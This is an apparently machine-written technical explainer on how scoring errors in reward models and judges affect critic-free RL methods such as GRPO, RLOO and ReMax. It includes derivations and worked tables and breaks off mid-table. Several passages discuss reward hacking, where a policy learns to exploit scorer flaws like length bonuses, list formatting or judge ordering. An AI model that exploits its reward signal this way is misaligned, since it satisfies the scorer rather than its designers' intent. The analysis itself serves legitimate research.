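# How reward-model errors affect critic-free reinforcement learning for language models

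## Training a language model without a critic

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers, a scorer rates them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This stage of training usually comes after the model has been pre-trained on large amounts of text and trained to imitate example answers. The model being trained is called the policy, which is a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The scorer is often a reward model, a neural network that stands in for human judgement.

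For several years the standard algorithm was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains an additional network, called a critic, to predict the score a response will get. Most critic-free methods instead sample several responses to the same prompt and compare their scores. The two best known are Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, and REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), an older estimator that *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer et al., 2024) applied to language models.

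### From a score to an update

Write π(y | x) for the probability that the policy gives response y to prompt x, and R(x, y) for the score. Training tries to raise the expected score,

J = Σ π(y | x) R(x, y),

where the sum runs over every possible response. Nobody can compute that sum, but the identity ∇π = π ∇ log π turns its gradient into an average over samples:

∇J = E[ R(x, y) ∇ log π(y | x) ].

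This expression is the policy gradient. The REINFORCE algorithm, published in 1992, estimates it from samples. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) derives PPO, GRPO and their descendants from the policy gradient. The trainer samples a response, scores it, finds the direction in parameter space that makes the response more probable, and steps along that direction by an amount proportional to the score.

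Using raw scores makes the update noisy. Suppose a reward model gives every response between 3 and 8 points. Training then pushes up the probability of every sampled response, including the bad ones. A bad response becomes less likely only because probabilities must sum to one and better responses get a bigger push. This averages out over endless samples, but with only a handful, the update depends heavily on which responses were sampled.

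The remedy is to subtract a number b, the baseline, from each score first. The expected gradient stays the same, because the subtracted term averages to zero:

E[ b ∇ log π(y | x) ] = b Σ π(y | x) ∇ log π(y | x) = b Σ ∇π(y | x)

= b ∇ Σ π(y | x) = b ∇1 = 0.

The argument holds only if b is independent of the response y, since otherwise b could not be moved outside the sum. Any such b is valid, but one near the policy's average score on that prompt reduces the noise by keeping R − b small. The difference R − b is called the advantage. A positive advantage makes the response more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

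### The critic, and why many pipelines dropped it

PPO gets its baseline from the critic, which many papers call a value model. It reads the prompt and the part of the response written so far, sₜ, and predicts the final score, V(sₜ). The prediction moves from token to token, so a good critic can in principle pick out the token at which a response went wrong. PPO records the movement at each step,

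δₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ),

where rₜ is zero until the last token and equals R there. It then adds up the later movements with shrinking weights:

Aₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

This is generalised advantage estimation with the discount factor set to 1, as is usual for language models. At λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel and leave R − V(sₜ), the reward minus a baseline. At lower values of λ, the advantage depends more on the critic's predictions, which reduces noise but lets the critic's errors affect the update. The critic learns by regression on the scores that responses received.

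PPO needs a lot of memory because it typically holds four models at once: the policy, a frozen reference copy, the reward model and the critic. The critic is usually as large as the policy, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which describes training a large production model with GRPO. *ReMax* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports that, for a policy of 7 billion parameters, the critic and its training state take up 46% of GPU memory, compared with 4% for the reward model. The critic-free method in that paper also ran about 1.6 times as fast as PPO.

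Critics are also hard to train on text. *DeepSeekMath* points out that a reward model normally scores only the finished response, which gives the critic little information for making accurate predictions at every token. Ahmadian and colleagues questioned whether critics are worth training. On a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, they lowered λ from 1 to 0, which made the update rely more on the critic's predictions, and the reward fell with each reduction. Plain REINFORCE beat PPO in every pairing of model and dataset they tried, by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate. They argue that a pre-trained model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible next tokens, so there is little of the severe noise that critics were invented to reduce in games and robotics.

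The case against critics is weaker in 2026 than it was in 2024. In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) trained a small reasoning model on 1,460 problems that it could already solve, a test that any sound training method should pass. Standard PPO improved at first and then collapsed. PPO's rule for limiting the size of updates caused part of the problem, and a different rule made training stable at λ = 1. Training still failed at λ = 0.99 because the critic predicted scores outside the possible range of 0 to 1. After the critic's output was confined to that range and a few other fixes were made, the critic-based method matched or beat a critic-free method that sampled 16 responses per prompt, while sampling only one itself. Dropping the critic is therefore a choice about compute and convenience rather than a mathematical necessity.

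### Baselines made from samples

Without a critic, the baseline has to come from scores. A group is a set of G responses to the same prompt, with scores R₁ to R_G.

RLOO compares each response with the average of the others:

Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (1 / (G − 1)) Σⱼ≠ᵢ Rⱼ.

The other responses are drawn separately, so this leave-one-out baseline does not depend on response i. This keeps the gradient estimate unbiased (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025).

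GRPO subtracts the mean of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R).

Implementations commonly add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when all the scores are equal. Every token of response i receives the same advantage. GRPO keeps PPO's limit on how far one update may move a token's probability. Its original form also averages the objective over the tokens in each response.

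Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right") comes from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), and drops both the division by the standard deviation and the averaging over length, on the ground that they distort the objective. Its advantage is

Aᵢ = Rᵢ − mean(R).

The group mean includes Rᵢ itself, so strictly it breaks the rule that a baseline must not depend on the response. This is harmless because Rᵢ − mean(R) is exactly (G − 1)/G times the RLOO advantage. The update has the same direction and is only slightly smaller, which a change in the learning rate can correct.

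If four responses score 7.1, 5.3, 4.7 and 2.9, their mean score is 5.0 and their standard deviation, with 4 as the divisor, is 1.5.

| Score | Mean of the other three | RLOO | Dr. GRPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1 | 4.3 | +2.8 | +2.1 | +1.4 |
| 5.3 | 4.9 | +0.4 | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| 4.7 | 5.1 | −0.4 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| 2.9 | 5.7 | −2.8 | −2.1 | −1.4 |

Within a single group, the three methods give advantages with the same signs and proportions. They differ only by a constant factor, which is 4/3 between RLOO and Dr. GRPO and 1.5 between Dr. GRPO and GRPO. The factor between Dr. GRPO and GRPO changes from prompt to prompt, so GRPO weights prompts differently from the other two.

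ReMax, the method of Li and colleagues, needs only one sampled response and one extra. The extra is the greedy response, which the policy produces by taking the most probable token at every step, and its score is the baseline:

A = R(sampled response) − R(greedy response).

If the greedy response to the prompt above had scored 6.0, using that score as the baseline would give a sampled response that scored 5.3 an advantage of −0.7. With RLOO, the same response had an advantage of +0.4. Both baselines are valid, but they would change the response's probability in opposite directions because each is a noisy estimate of the policy's average reward.

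REINFORCE++, from Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE++*, looks beyond the prompt. Its basic version can work with a single response per prompt and standardises over the whole training batch, often a thousand responses or more:

A = (R − mean of the batch) / (standard deviation of the batch).

A prompt harder than average then yields mostly negative advantages, whatever the policy writes. A second version for reasoning tasks avoids this by subtracting the group mean and then standardising the result over the batch.

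### Where the scores come from

Let R be the observed reward, the score that training uses, and r the true reward, the score the designer intended. The error is e = R − r. The form of the error depends a good deal on the kind of scorer.

People, or another model, mark which of two responses to a prompt is better, and a learned reward model is trained to give that response the higher score. The training loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same amount to the scores of all responses to a prompt would not change the loss. The absolute level of a score therefore means little. *DeepSeekMath* gives this as a reason why comparing responses within a group suits learned reward models.

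A language-model judge is a general-purpose model instructed to grade responses, sometimes using a reference answer or a rubric (a list of criteria for that prompt). It doesn't need to be trained on preference data.

A checker applies a rule or runs a test. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Mroueh (2025) lists three kinds: matching the final answer against a known one, running code against unit tests, and checking constraints such as output format. The reward is usually 1 or 0. Mroueh notes that a language-model judge can replace the checker in the training loop when no reference answer exists.

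Group methods have used both learned reward models and automatic checkers. The first GRPO runs in *DeepSeekMath* scored 64 responses per question with a learned reward model, even though the task was mathematics and a rule had produced the reward model's training labels. In 2025, checkers replaced learned reward models for mathematics and code. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, for example, gave a response 1 point if it contained the correct final answer and 0 otherwise. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) applied GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards to theoretical physics.

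Critic-free methods are still used with learned scorers. Hu and colleagues compared GRPO, RLOO and ReMax on general instructions with a reward model trained on about 700,000 human preferences, and Qi and colleagues tested their method on rubric-based rewards in 2026. Sun and van der Schaar (2025) observe in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* that most tasks have no rule that could decide them, so the reward for summarising well or giving sensible advice has to be learned from data. According to *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026), replacing the checker in GRPO with a learned reward model brings reward hacking back.

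### Over-optimisation and the KL penalty

Most papers on this subject use "reward hacking" as another name for over-optimisation, in which training keeps raising the observed reward while the true reward stalls or falls. Some reserve the term for cases where the true reward falls. Reward hacking is hard to measure because the true reward is normally a human opinion, and collecting new opinions at every step of training is too expensive.

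In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a method that later work has copied. They treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. This gold reward model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. Smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from those labels. The policy was then trained against one of these smaller models, the proxy. The gold model also scored the results, but its scores had no influence on the updates.

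The proxy's score kept climbing. The gold score climbed with it for a while, then turned and fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution has moved from its starting point, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

gold score = d (α − β log d),

where α and β depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), and by e times that distance the whole gain has gone. Larger proxies had a smaller β and so a later and higher peak. More preference data helped too, although below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance.

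Gao and colleagues show that if a proxy score were the gold score plus independent noise, either normally distributed or tightly bounded, the gold score would rise less than the proxy predicted, but harder optimisation would never reduce it. The gold score did fall, so the errors must have been of some other kind. The experiment is limited because the gold score also comes from a model. It measures how far a policy drifts from what the gold model scores highly, but cannot detect the gold model's own mistakes about people.

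The usual precaution is a KL penalty, a cost on moving away from a reference model, normally the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning. Ahmadian and colleagues subtract it from the reward:

R = score − κ log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ).

The logarithm of the ratio between the policy's and the reference model's probabilities, averaged over the policy's responses, equals the KL divergence from the reference. GRPO puts the KL penalty in the training loss instead of the reward, which keeps it out of the advantage. The penalty is meant to keep the policy close to the reference model, because the reward model has learned from responses like the reference model's and becomes unreliable on text that looks very different.

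Researchers disagree about how much the penalty helps. Ahmadian and colleagues call it crucial because the policy's text loses coherence without it. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, it acted like stopping training early. At a given distance from the starting policy, the gold score was no better with the penalty than without it, though they warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings. Many reasoning pipelines have since dropped the penalty. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* justifies this by arguing that a rule-based reward does not become less accurate when the policy's writing changes, and that removing the reference model saves memory. The accuracy argument is reasonable for a rule that captures the whole goal but weaker for one that captures only part of it, and Mroueh cites earlier work in which policies with a weak penalty learned to exploit checks on output constraints.

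A recent study asks how far from the reference a policy can profitably go. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The achievable gain grew roughly as

√( min( log M, K ) ),

where M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K passes log M, further movement buys nothing and risks over-optimisation. Data is a slow remedy as well. By this formula, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises the ceiling by about 12%. The study selected among responses or reweighted them and did no reinforcement learning, so it describes what a proxy can support and leaves open how quickly GRPO or RLOO would use it up.

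Gao and colleagues trained with PPO, where a separate network supplied the baseline. In a group method, each score is the reward for its own response and also helps set the baseline for the other responses to the same prompt. This raises the question of how errors in some of the scores affect a single update, and how they affect a policy over thousands of updates.

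## How one wrong score changes every advantage in the group

To see what scoring mistakes do to an update, write each observed reward as the true reward plus an error, Rᵢ = rᵢ + eᵢ, and split the error into three parts:

eᵢ = a + u(yᵢ) + nᵢ.

The shared error a is the same for every response to the prompt. A reward model that marks down anything written on an unfamiliar subject makes a shared error. The systematic error u(yᵢ) depends on some property of the response, such as its length. Any constant in it belongs in a, so u averages zero over the policy's responses. The random error nᵢ has variance s² and averages zero for every response, as when a language-model judge gives slightly different scores to the same text on different calls. (A right-or-wrong checker cannot err this way, because it can only score a right answer too low. Its random errors need separate treatment.)

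Subtracting the group mean gives

Rᵢ − mean(R) = (rᵢ − mean(r)) + (eᵢ − mean(e)),

which is the advantage under perfect scoring plus a centred error. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, start from the same equation in their study of language-model judges. The shared error a appears both in eᵢ and in mean(e), so it cancels:

eᵢ − mean(e) = (u(yᵢ) − mean(u)) + (nᵢ − mean(n)).

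The shared error a cancels exactly, however large it is. It also cancels in RLOO and in ReMax, where the baseline is the score of a greedy response to the same prompt and so contains the same error. The basic version of REINFORCE++ subtracts the mean over a whole batch of prompts, which leaves most of one prompt's shared error.

Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, rewrite the update in a way that makes the cancellation obvious. Let Sᵢ stand for ∇ log π(yᵢ | x), the direction in parameter space that makes response i more probable. Statisticians call it the score function, though it has nothing to do with reward scores. With the leave-one-out baseline, the update for one prompt is

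(1/G) Σᵢ Sᵢ · (1/(G − 1)) Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Rᵢ − Rⱼ).

Each pair of responses enters this sum twice, once as Sᵢ(Rᵢ − Rⱼ) and once as Sⱼ(Rⱼ − Rᵢ). Together these make (Sᵢ − Sⱼ)(Rᵢ − Rⱼ), so the update is the average over all pairs of

½ (Sᵢ − Sⱼ)(Rᵢ − Rⱼ).

Only differences between scores enter, and an error common to both scores drops out of each difference.

### One wrong score among eight

Suppose the score for one response is off by d. The group mean moves by d/G, so that response's advantage moves by d(1 − 1/G) and every other advantage moves by −d/G, even though the other scores were correct.

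If eight responses have a mean true reward of 5.0 and the reward model gives the worst one 8.0 instead of 4.0, the error is d = 4 and the group mean rises to 5.5.

| True reward | Advantage with correct scores | Advantage after the error | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | +1.0 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 5.6 | +0.6 | +0.1 | −0.5 |
| 5.4 | +0.4 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| 5.2 | +0.2 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| 4.8 | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.5 |
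| 4.6 | −0.4 | −0.9 | −0.5 |
| 4.4 | −0.6 | −1.1 | −0.5 |
| 4.0 (scored 8.0) | −1.0 | +2.5 | +3.5 |

Training now reinforces the worst response most strongly and makes two better-than-average responses less likely. If the reward model had instead underrated the best response, giving it 2.0 rather than 6.0, every other advantage would have risen by 0.5, and the responses worth 4.8 and 4.6 would have become more likely.

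In a larger group, the error changes the advantage of each other response less, but it affects more responses. The total change across these other responses is always d(1 − 1/G), equal in size to the change in the misjudged response's advantage and opposite in direction.

This makes a bad score hard to correct once the advantages have been computed. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *STAR-GRPO* that reducing a suspicious response's advantage does not change the advantages already assigned to the others. In the example, setting the overrated response's advantage to zero would still leave the responses worth 5.4 and 5.2 with negative advantages.

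Over many groups, though, the error's effect on the other responses does little harm. The error adds −(d/G)Sⱼ to the update for each other response j. The policy drew these responses independently of the misjudged one, and Sⱼ averages zero, as in the proof that a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged, so these terms cancel in the long run. Whether the push towards the misjudged response also cancels depends on the kind of error.

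### How much noise reaches each advantage

Consider random errors first, and suppose they are independent across responses. The centred error is

nᵢ − mean(n) = (1 − 1/G) nᵢ − (1/G) Σⱼ≠ᵢ nⱼ,

and because the variances of independent terms add, its variance is

(1 − 1/G)² s² + (G − 1) s²/G² = s² (1 − 1/G).

With the leave-one-out baseline, the response's own error contributes a variance of s² and the average of the other G − 1 errors adds s²/(G − 1), for a total of s²G/(G − 1). A fixed baseline equal to the policy's true average observed reward on the prompt adds no noise, so the variance stays at s².

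| Baseline | Noise variance | G = 2 | G = 8 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group mean | s²(1 − 1/G) | 0.50 s² | 0.88 s² | 0.98 s² |
| Exact fixed baseline | s² | 1.00 s² | 1.00 s² | 1.00 s² |
| Leave-one-out | s²G/(G − 1) | 2.00 s² | 1.14 s² | 1.02 s² |

The group mean appears to do better than an exact baseline because it shrinks the whole advantage, including the true part. The leave-one-out advantage is always G/(G − 1) times the mean-centred one, so its signal and noise are larger by the same factor, and neither method is more accurate. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, compares the group mean to grading on a curve that includes the student's own score, and expects only a modest difference from leaving that score out. After allowing for the rescaling, both methods have G/(G − 1) times the scoring noise of an exact baseline, which is twice as much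 for pairs of responses but only 14% more for groups of eight.

Errors within a group may also move together. A judge that grades all eight responses in one call might be in effect lenient or harsh towards the whole set. If every pair of random errors has correlation c, each error behaves like a common part with variance cs² plus an independent part with variance (1 − c)s². Centring removes the common part and leaves

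s² (1 − c)(1 − 1/G).

Even an exact fixed baseline cannot remove the leniency of a particular scoring call, because it contains only the scorer's average leniency. The leave-one-out advantage has noise s²(1 − c)G/(G − 1), which is lower than the noise with the fixed baseline whenever the correlation c exceeds 1/G, or 0.125 for eight responses.

Correlation between responses to the same prompt reduces the noise in a typical advantage, although Zheng and colleagues list it among the things that make noise worse in practice. The formula still holds on average over the group when some pairs are more correlated than others, with c as the average correlation. But uneven correlation can still do harm. If a judge misreads all the long responses in a group in the same way, the errors push the policy toward longer or shorter responses and don't offset one another within that update.

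### What the errors do to the expected update

Noise slows training down, but a bias in the expected update sends it somewhere else. To find the bias under the leave-one-out baseline, take the average of Sᵢ(Rᵢ − Rⱼ) for any other response j. The policy drew the two responses independently, so the average of SᵢRⱼ is the average of Sᵢ, which is zero, times the average of Rⱼ. That leaves the average of SᵢRᵢ. Since S averages zero, this is the covariance of the reward with the score function:

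E[update] = E[S R] = Cov(R, S).

Covariances add, so the parts of the observed reward contribute separately:

Cov(R, S) = Cov(r, S) + Cov(a, S) + Cov(u, S) + Cov(n, S).

The true gradient is Cov(r, S). For a given prompt a is a constant, so Cov(a, S) = 0. The random error averages zero for every response, so Cov(n, S) = 0 too. The bias is whatever remains:

bias = Cov(u, S).

If the trainer subtracts the group mean instead, the mean contains Rᵢ/G, and that term does not average out. *Dr. Kernel* (2026), a paper on training models to write fast code for graphics processors, shows that this multiplies the whole expected gradient by 1 − 1/G. The true gradient and the bias shrink by the same factor, so the bias becomes (1 − 1/G) Cov(u, S). If all groups are the same size, a higher learning rate makes up the difference. If group sizes vary, the factor varies too, and small groups count for slightly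 less than they should.

An exact baseline would also give Cov(u, S), because a constant has zero covariance with any variable. The sampled baseline therefore adds noise to the update but does not change the direction of the bias, which comes entirely from the scorer.

What that direction is follows from the identity π∇ log π = ∇π:

Cov(u, S) = Σ π(y | x) u(y) ∇ log π(y | x) = ∇ Σ π(y | x) u(y).

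The bias is the gradient of the policy's average systematic error, and each update follows the sum of this gradient and the gradient of the true reward. If a reward model gives an unearned bonus for each extra word, the bias points towards longer responses. Its size is the bonus per word times how fast the policy's average length can grow as its parameters change.

Suppose the policy writes a bulleted list with probability q, and the reward model overrates every list by half a point. The bias in the gradient with respect to the log-odds of writing a list is then 0.5·q(1 − q). It is 0.125 when half the responses are lists and about 0.005 when one in a hundred is. It is zero at q = 0, because the policy never writes a list, and at q = 1, because every response gets the same error and the advantages don't change. In between, the bias raises q with each update, and these increases can compound.

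Some systematic errors only change the speed of learning. If a reward model compresses scores toward the average, its error is u = −k(r − average r), which gives a bias of −k Cov(r, S). When k is below 1, the update is smaller but keeps the right direction.

The proof works only if the advantage is linear in the scores and the scorer judges each response on its own. Dividing by the group's standard deviation breaks the linearity. *Le Critique* (2026) gives a sufficient condition at the token level: a baseline adds no bias if the information used to compute it is independent of the current token, given the preceding text. If a judge reads all eight responses side by side, the score of response j can depend on response i, so the average of SᵢRⱼ need not be zero, which can introduce a bias that separate scoring does not.

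Zhou and colleagues prove a theorem about how much noise the sampled baseline adds to the whole update. They compare the group estimate with an oracle estimate that uses the exact expected reward as its baseline. For a fixed prompt, the mean squared error of the group estimate equals the oracle's, which falls as 1/G, plus a remainder that falls as 1/G². With 64 responses per prompt, as in *DeepSeekMath*, they consider the remainder negligible. The oracle's baseline is the average of whatever reward the trainer uses, so the theorem doesn't guarantee protection against bad rewards. If the reward overrates lists, training with the oracle's baseline also teaches the model to write lists.

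The same analysis applies to choosing a group size when the total number of responses is fixed, since larger groups mean fewer prompts. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) divides the gradient's error into variation between prompts and variation within them, and finds that the best group size depends on a ratio of the two. Random scoring errors increase the variation within prompts but not between them, so a noisier scorer is a reason to use larger groups and fewer prompts.

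### How often noise reverses an advantage

An advantage has the wrong sign when the centred noise outweighs the true gap between a response and the group mean. Zheng and colleagues calculate how often this happens if the errors are independent and normally distributed. For a true gap of size Δ,

P(correct sign) = Φ( Δ / (s √(1 − 1/G)) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. With G = 8, a gap of one standard deviation of the true rewards, and noise of the same size, this is Φ(1.07) = 0.86. Noise reverses about 14% of such advantages.

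Most responses lie closer to the mean than that, so 14% is optimistic, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge. If the true rewards are normally distributed too, the share of all responses with the wrong sign is arctan(s/σ)/π, where σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards.

| σ²/s² | Wrong signs at a gap of σ | Wrong signs at a gap of σ/2 | Wrong signs over all responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 22% | 35% | 30% |
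| 1 | 14% | 30% | 25% |
| 2 | 7% | 22% | 20% |
| 4 | 2% | 14% | 15% |

Even when a scorer's noise has half the standard deviation of the true rewards, about one response in seven gets an advantage with the wrong sign. This overall share does not depend on the group size G. For a response whose true reward is σ from the group mean, scored with noise of standard deviation σ, the error rate rises slightly with group size, from 14% for eight responses towards 16% for very large groups. Larger groups don't help because most of the noise in an advantage comes from the response's own score, and sampling other responses cannot average that away.

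Noise does limited harm to training because it mostly reverses small advantages, which have little influence, and it exaggerates correct advantages as often as it reduces them. As long as the advantage stays linear in the scores, noise does not change the expected update. But if the noise variance equals the variance of the true rewards, and the size of S is unrelated to the reward, the trainer needs roughly twice as many responses for an equally precise update.

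Zheng and colleagues measured judge noise on 60 travel plans written for groups of two to eight people with conflicting wishes. They rewrote each plan 55 times, keeping the itinerary but changing the presentation, such as the order in which the text discussed the travellers. Three language-model judges scored every version from 1 to 10. For medium- and high-quality plans, the variance across rewrites averaged 0.59 with two travellers and 1.10 with eight, or standard deviations of about 0.8 and 1.05 points. Changing the order of the travellers in one plan moved a score from Gemini-3-Flash by up to 2 points, and scores from DeepSeek-V4-Flash ranged from 3.5 to 8.3. Whether a one-point error is large depends on how much true quality varies among a policy's responses to one prompt, which the experiment did not measure.

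Zheng and colleagues treat these differences as random error, but they are partly systematic. At the settings used, Gemini-3-Flash gave identical text the same score every time, so all of its variation came from the wording. Such an error looks like noise within one group, but over training it enters Cov(u, S), because a policy can learn to discuss the travellers in the order the judge scores highest.

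### Whether group advantages are biased

*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that group methods underestimate advantages on hard prompts and overestimate them on easy ones, even when every score is correct. The sampled baseline still adds no direction of its own. These two results seem to conflict only because they average over different sets of groups.

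Yang and colleagues consider rewards of 0 or 1, with p for the policy's chance of success on a prompt. If all the responses in a group succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero, so they set such tied groups aside and look only at groups with mixed rewards. Among those, the average baseline is

(p − pᴳ) / (1 − (1 − p)ᴳ − pᴳ),

which is too high when p is below one half. For p = 0.1 and G = 8 it comes to 0.176 instead of 0.1. But 43% of groups on this prompt contain no success at all and have a baseline of 0. Put them back, and the average baseline returns to exactly 0.1.

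It helps to follow right and wrong responses separately.

| Response (p = 0.1, G = 8) | Exact advantage | Average in mixed groups | Chance that its group is mixed | Average over all groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | +0.900 | +0.788 | almost 100% | +0.788 |
| Wrong | −0.100 | −0.168 | 52% | −0.088 |

A wrong response gets too large a penalty in groups with mixed scores and no penalty in groups where all scores are tied. Averaged over all groups, the advantages of correct and wrong responses are both 7/8 of their exact values. This is the factor 1 − 1/G for groups of G = 8 responses, and a leave-one-out baseline removes it.

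Yang and colleagues note that tied groups produce no update, and that setting them aside leaves the course of training unchanged. The average update from mixed groups therefore points in the same direction as the average over all groups, but is 1.76 times as long in this example. A trainer that discards tied groups and draws new prompts to fill the batch changes only the overall step size. The balance between prompts would shift only if the trainer kept resampling the same prompt until it got a mixed group, because that would give hard and easy prompts more weight.

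The paper's remedy, which gives more weight to right answers on hard prompts and less on easy ones, raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's average over five mathematics benchmarks from 46.5% to 48.7%. Removing a bias probably does not explain the gain, because doubling the group size to 16 cuts the gap in the baseline at p = 0.1 from 0.076 to 0.023 but raised the average only to 47.0% in the paper's experiments. A simpler explanation is that extra weight on rare successes is useful in itself.

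A biased advantage can also be mistaken for a biased gradient when a model acts over several turns. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that GRPO's advantage at a later turn is biased, because the baseline estimates the expected reward from the start of the conversation and ignores what has happened since. But this error depends only on what happened before the turn, so it satisfies the condition in *Le Critique* and averages out of the gradient. It still adds noise, which may be considerable in long tasks.

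Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, accept that the group mean is unbiased over all possible groups but object to its errors in particular groups. When a group's mean falls below the policy's true average, every advantage in that group is too high. They estimated the true average on 80 tasks from 128 responses each, then repeatedly drew groups of eight, and found inflated advantages about half the time. An unbiased but noisy baseline should produce this result, and in the other half of the groups the advantages are too low. Garg and colleagues argue that the two errors don't offset each other in practice, because overestimates make the policy settle too early on a few kinds of answer. This claim is about how training unfolds over many updates, so the expected value of a single update can't confirm or refute it.

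They also object that failed responses can gain probability because the rest of the group did worse. They trained models to judge which of two answers was correct, with rewards of 1 and 0.5 for correct verdicts and −1 and −2 for wrong ones. In one example, a wrong verdict scored −1 in a group with a mean of −1.125, so its advantage was +0.125. In one early training batch, 18% of responses were failures with positive advantages.

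An exact baseline would also give a hesitant mistake, scored −1, a positive advantage whenever the policy's true average reward was below −1, so sampling the baseline is not the cause. Making that mistake more likely is correct if the designer prefers it to a confident mistake, scored −2. If all failures are equally bad, the difference between the two scores is a systematic error in the reward, and the update follows it like any other.

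CoRPO, the alternative proposed by Garg and colleagues, keeps the baseline from falling below a correctness threshold, here zero, so a failed response cannot get a positive advantage. The threshold introduces a bias because a response's own score can determine whether it applies. Garg and colleagues describe this bias as protective. When trained on coding problems, models using CoRPO averaged 65.5% accuracy on coding, compared with 67.1% for GRPO, and 61.7% on mathematics, compared with 60.2%. When trained on mathematics, they scored 1.5 points lower than GRPO on mathematics and only 0.2 points higher on coding.

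## Dividing by the group's standard deviation

GRPO's advantage is not linear in the scores, because the scores also determine the number it divides by.

Multiply every reward in a group by a positive constant c. The mean and the standard deviation both grow by the same factor, so

(cRᵢ − c·mean(R)) / (c·std(R)) = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R).

Dividing by the group's standard deviation keeps the order of the responses and the proportions between the gaps in their scores, but removes the size of those gaps. Four responses with scores of 3, 4, 5 and 6 get the same advantages as four with scores of 3.00, 3.01, 3.02 and 3.03.

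In the extreme case, G − 1 responses have the same score and the remaining one scores higher by d. The mean is d/G above the common score, so the odd response lies d(G − 1)/G above the mean and each of the others lies d/G below it. The variance is

(1/G) [ (d(G − 1)/G)² + (G − 1)(d/G)² ] = d²(G − 1)/G²,

and the standard deviation is d√(G − 1)/G. Dividing by it gives the odd response an advantage of √(G − 1) and each of the others −1/√(G − 1). The gap d has cancelled. With eight responses the advantages are +2.65 and −0.38, and with 64 they are +7.94 and −0.13. No response in a group of G can get more than √(G − 1), so the odd response always receives the maximum.

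Only the small constant in the denominator makes any difference. For a group of eight, the odd response gets these advantages:

| Gap d | Mean-centring only | GRPO, constant 10⁻⁶ | GRPO, constant 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.75 | 2.65 | 2.65 |
| 0.001 | 0.000875 | 2.64 | 2.03 |
| 0.00001 | 0.00000875 | 2.03 | 0.08 |

If the gap is an error, an error of 0.001 has almost the same effect as an error of 10. Dividing by the standard deviation also limits the damage from very large errors. Suppose seven responses score between 4.4 and 6.0, and a bug gives the eighth a score of 80. Mean-centring alone would give the eighth an advantage of +65.5, while GRPO gives it +2.65. But the outlier also inflates the standard deviation, which squeezes the other seven advantages into the range −0.41 to −0.34, so the update hardly distinguishes the best of those responses from the worst.

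### Groups of equally good responses

Let σ² be the variance of the true rewards within a group and s² the variance of independent random errors. Errors then account for about s²/(σ² + s²) of the variance of the advantages. If the responses are equally good, σ is zero and errors account for all of the variance, however small they are.

When the policy has mastered a prompt or cannot do it at all, its responses often all have the same true reward. A correct checker gives these responses identical scores, so their advantages are all zero, but a learned reward model almost never gives two different texts exactly the same score.

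Suppose a reward model scores four responses to each of two prompts. The responses to the first prompt score 7.1, 5.3, 4.7 and 2.9, and these gaps reflect real differences in quality. The responses to the second prompt are all equally good, but the reward model gives three of them 5.00 and the fourth 5.01.

| Denominator | Best response to the first prompt | Overrated response to the second |
|---|---|---|
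| None (Dr. GRPO) | +2.1 | +0.0075 |
| Standard deviation of the centred rewards across both prompts | +1.98 | +0.0071 |
| Standard deviation of each group (GRPO) | +1.4 | +1.73 |

Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, an error of a hundredth of a point in a group with nearly equal rewards can move the policy more than a real difference of more than two points from the mean in a group with widely spread rewards.

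The harm this does depends on the kind of error. If the errors in a tied group are random and have the same distribution for every response, the advantages are unrelated to the responses' content. Their effects still cancel over many updates, but they add a lot of noise along the way. The squared advantages in a group sum to G whenever the scores differ at all, so a tied group contributes as much to the total as an informative one. If three groups in four are tied, three-quarters of the total squared advantage is noise, even with a very precise scorer.

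A systematic error does not cancel. Suppose half of the policy's responses to a prompt are bulleted lists, all responses are equally good, and the reward model slightly overrates lists. In groups of eight, the average push on the log-odds of writing a list is as follows:

| Overrating of lists | Mean-centring only | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
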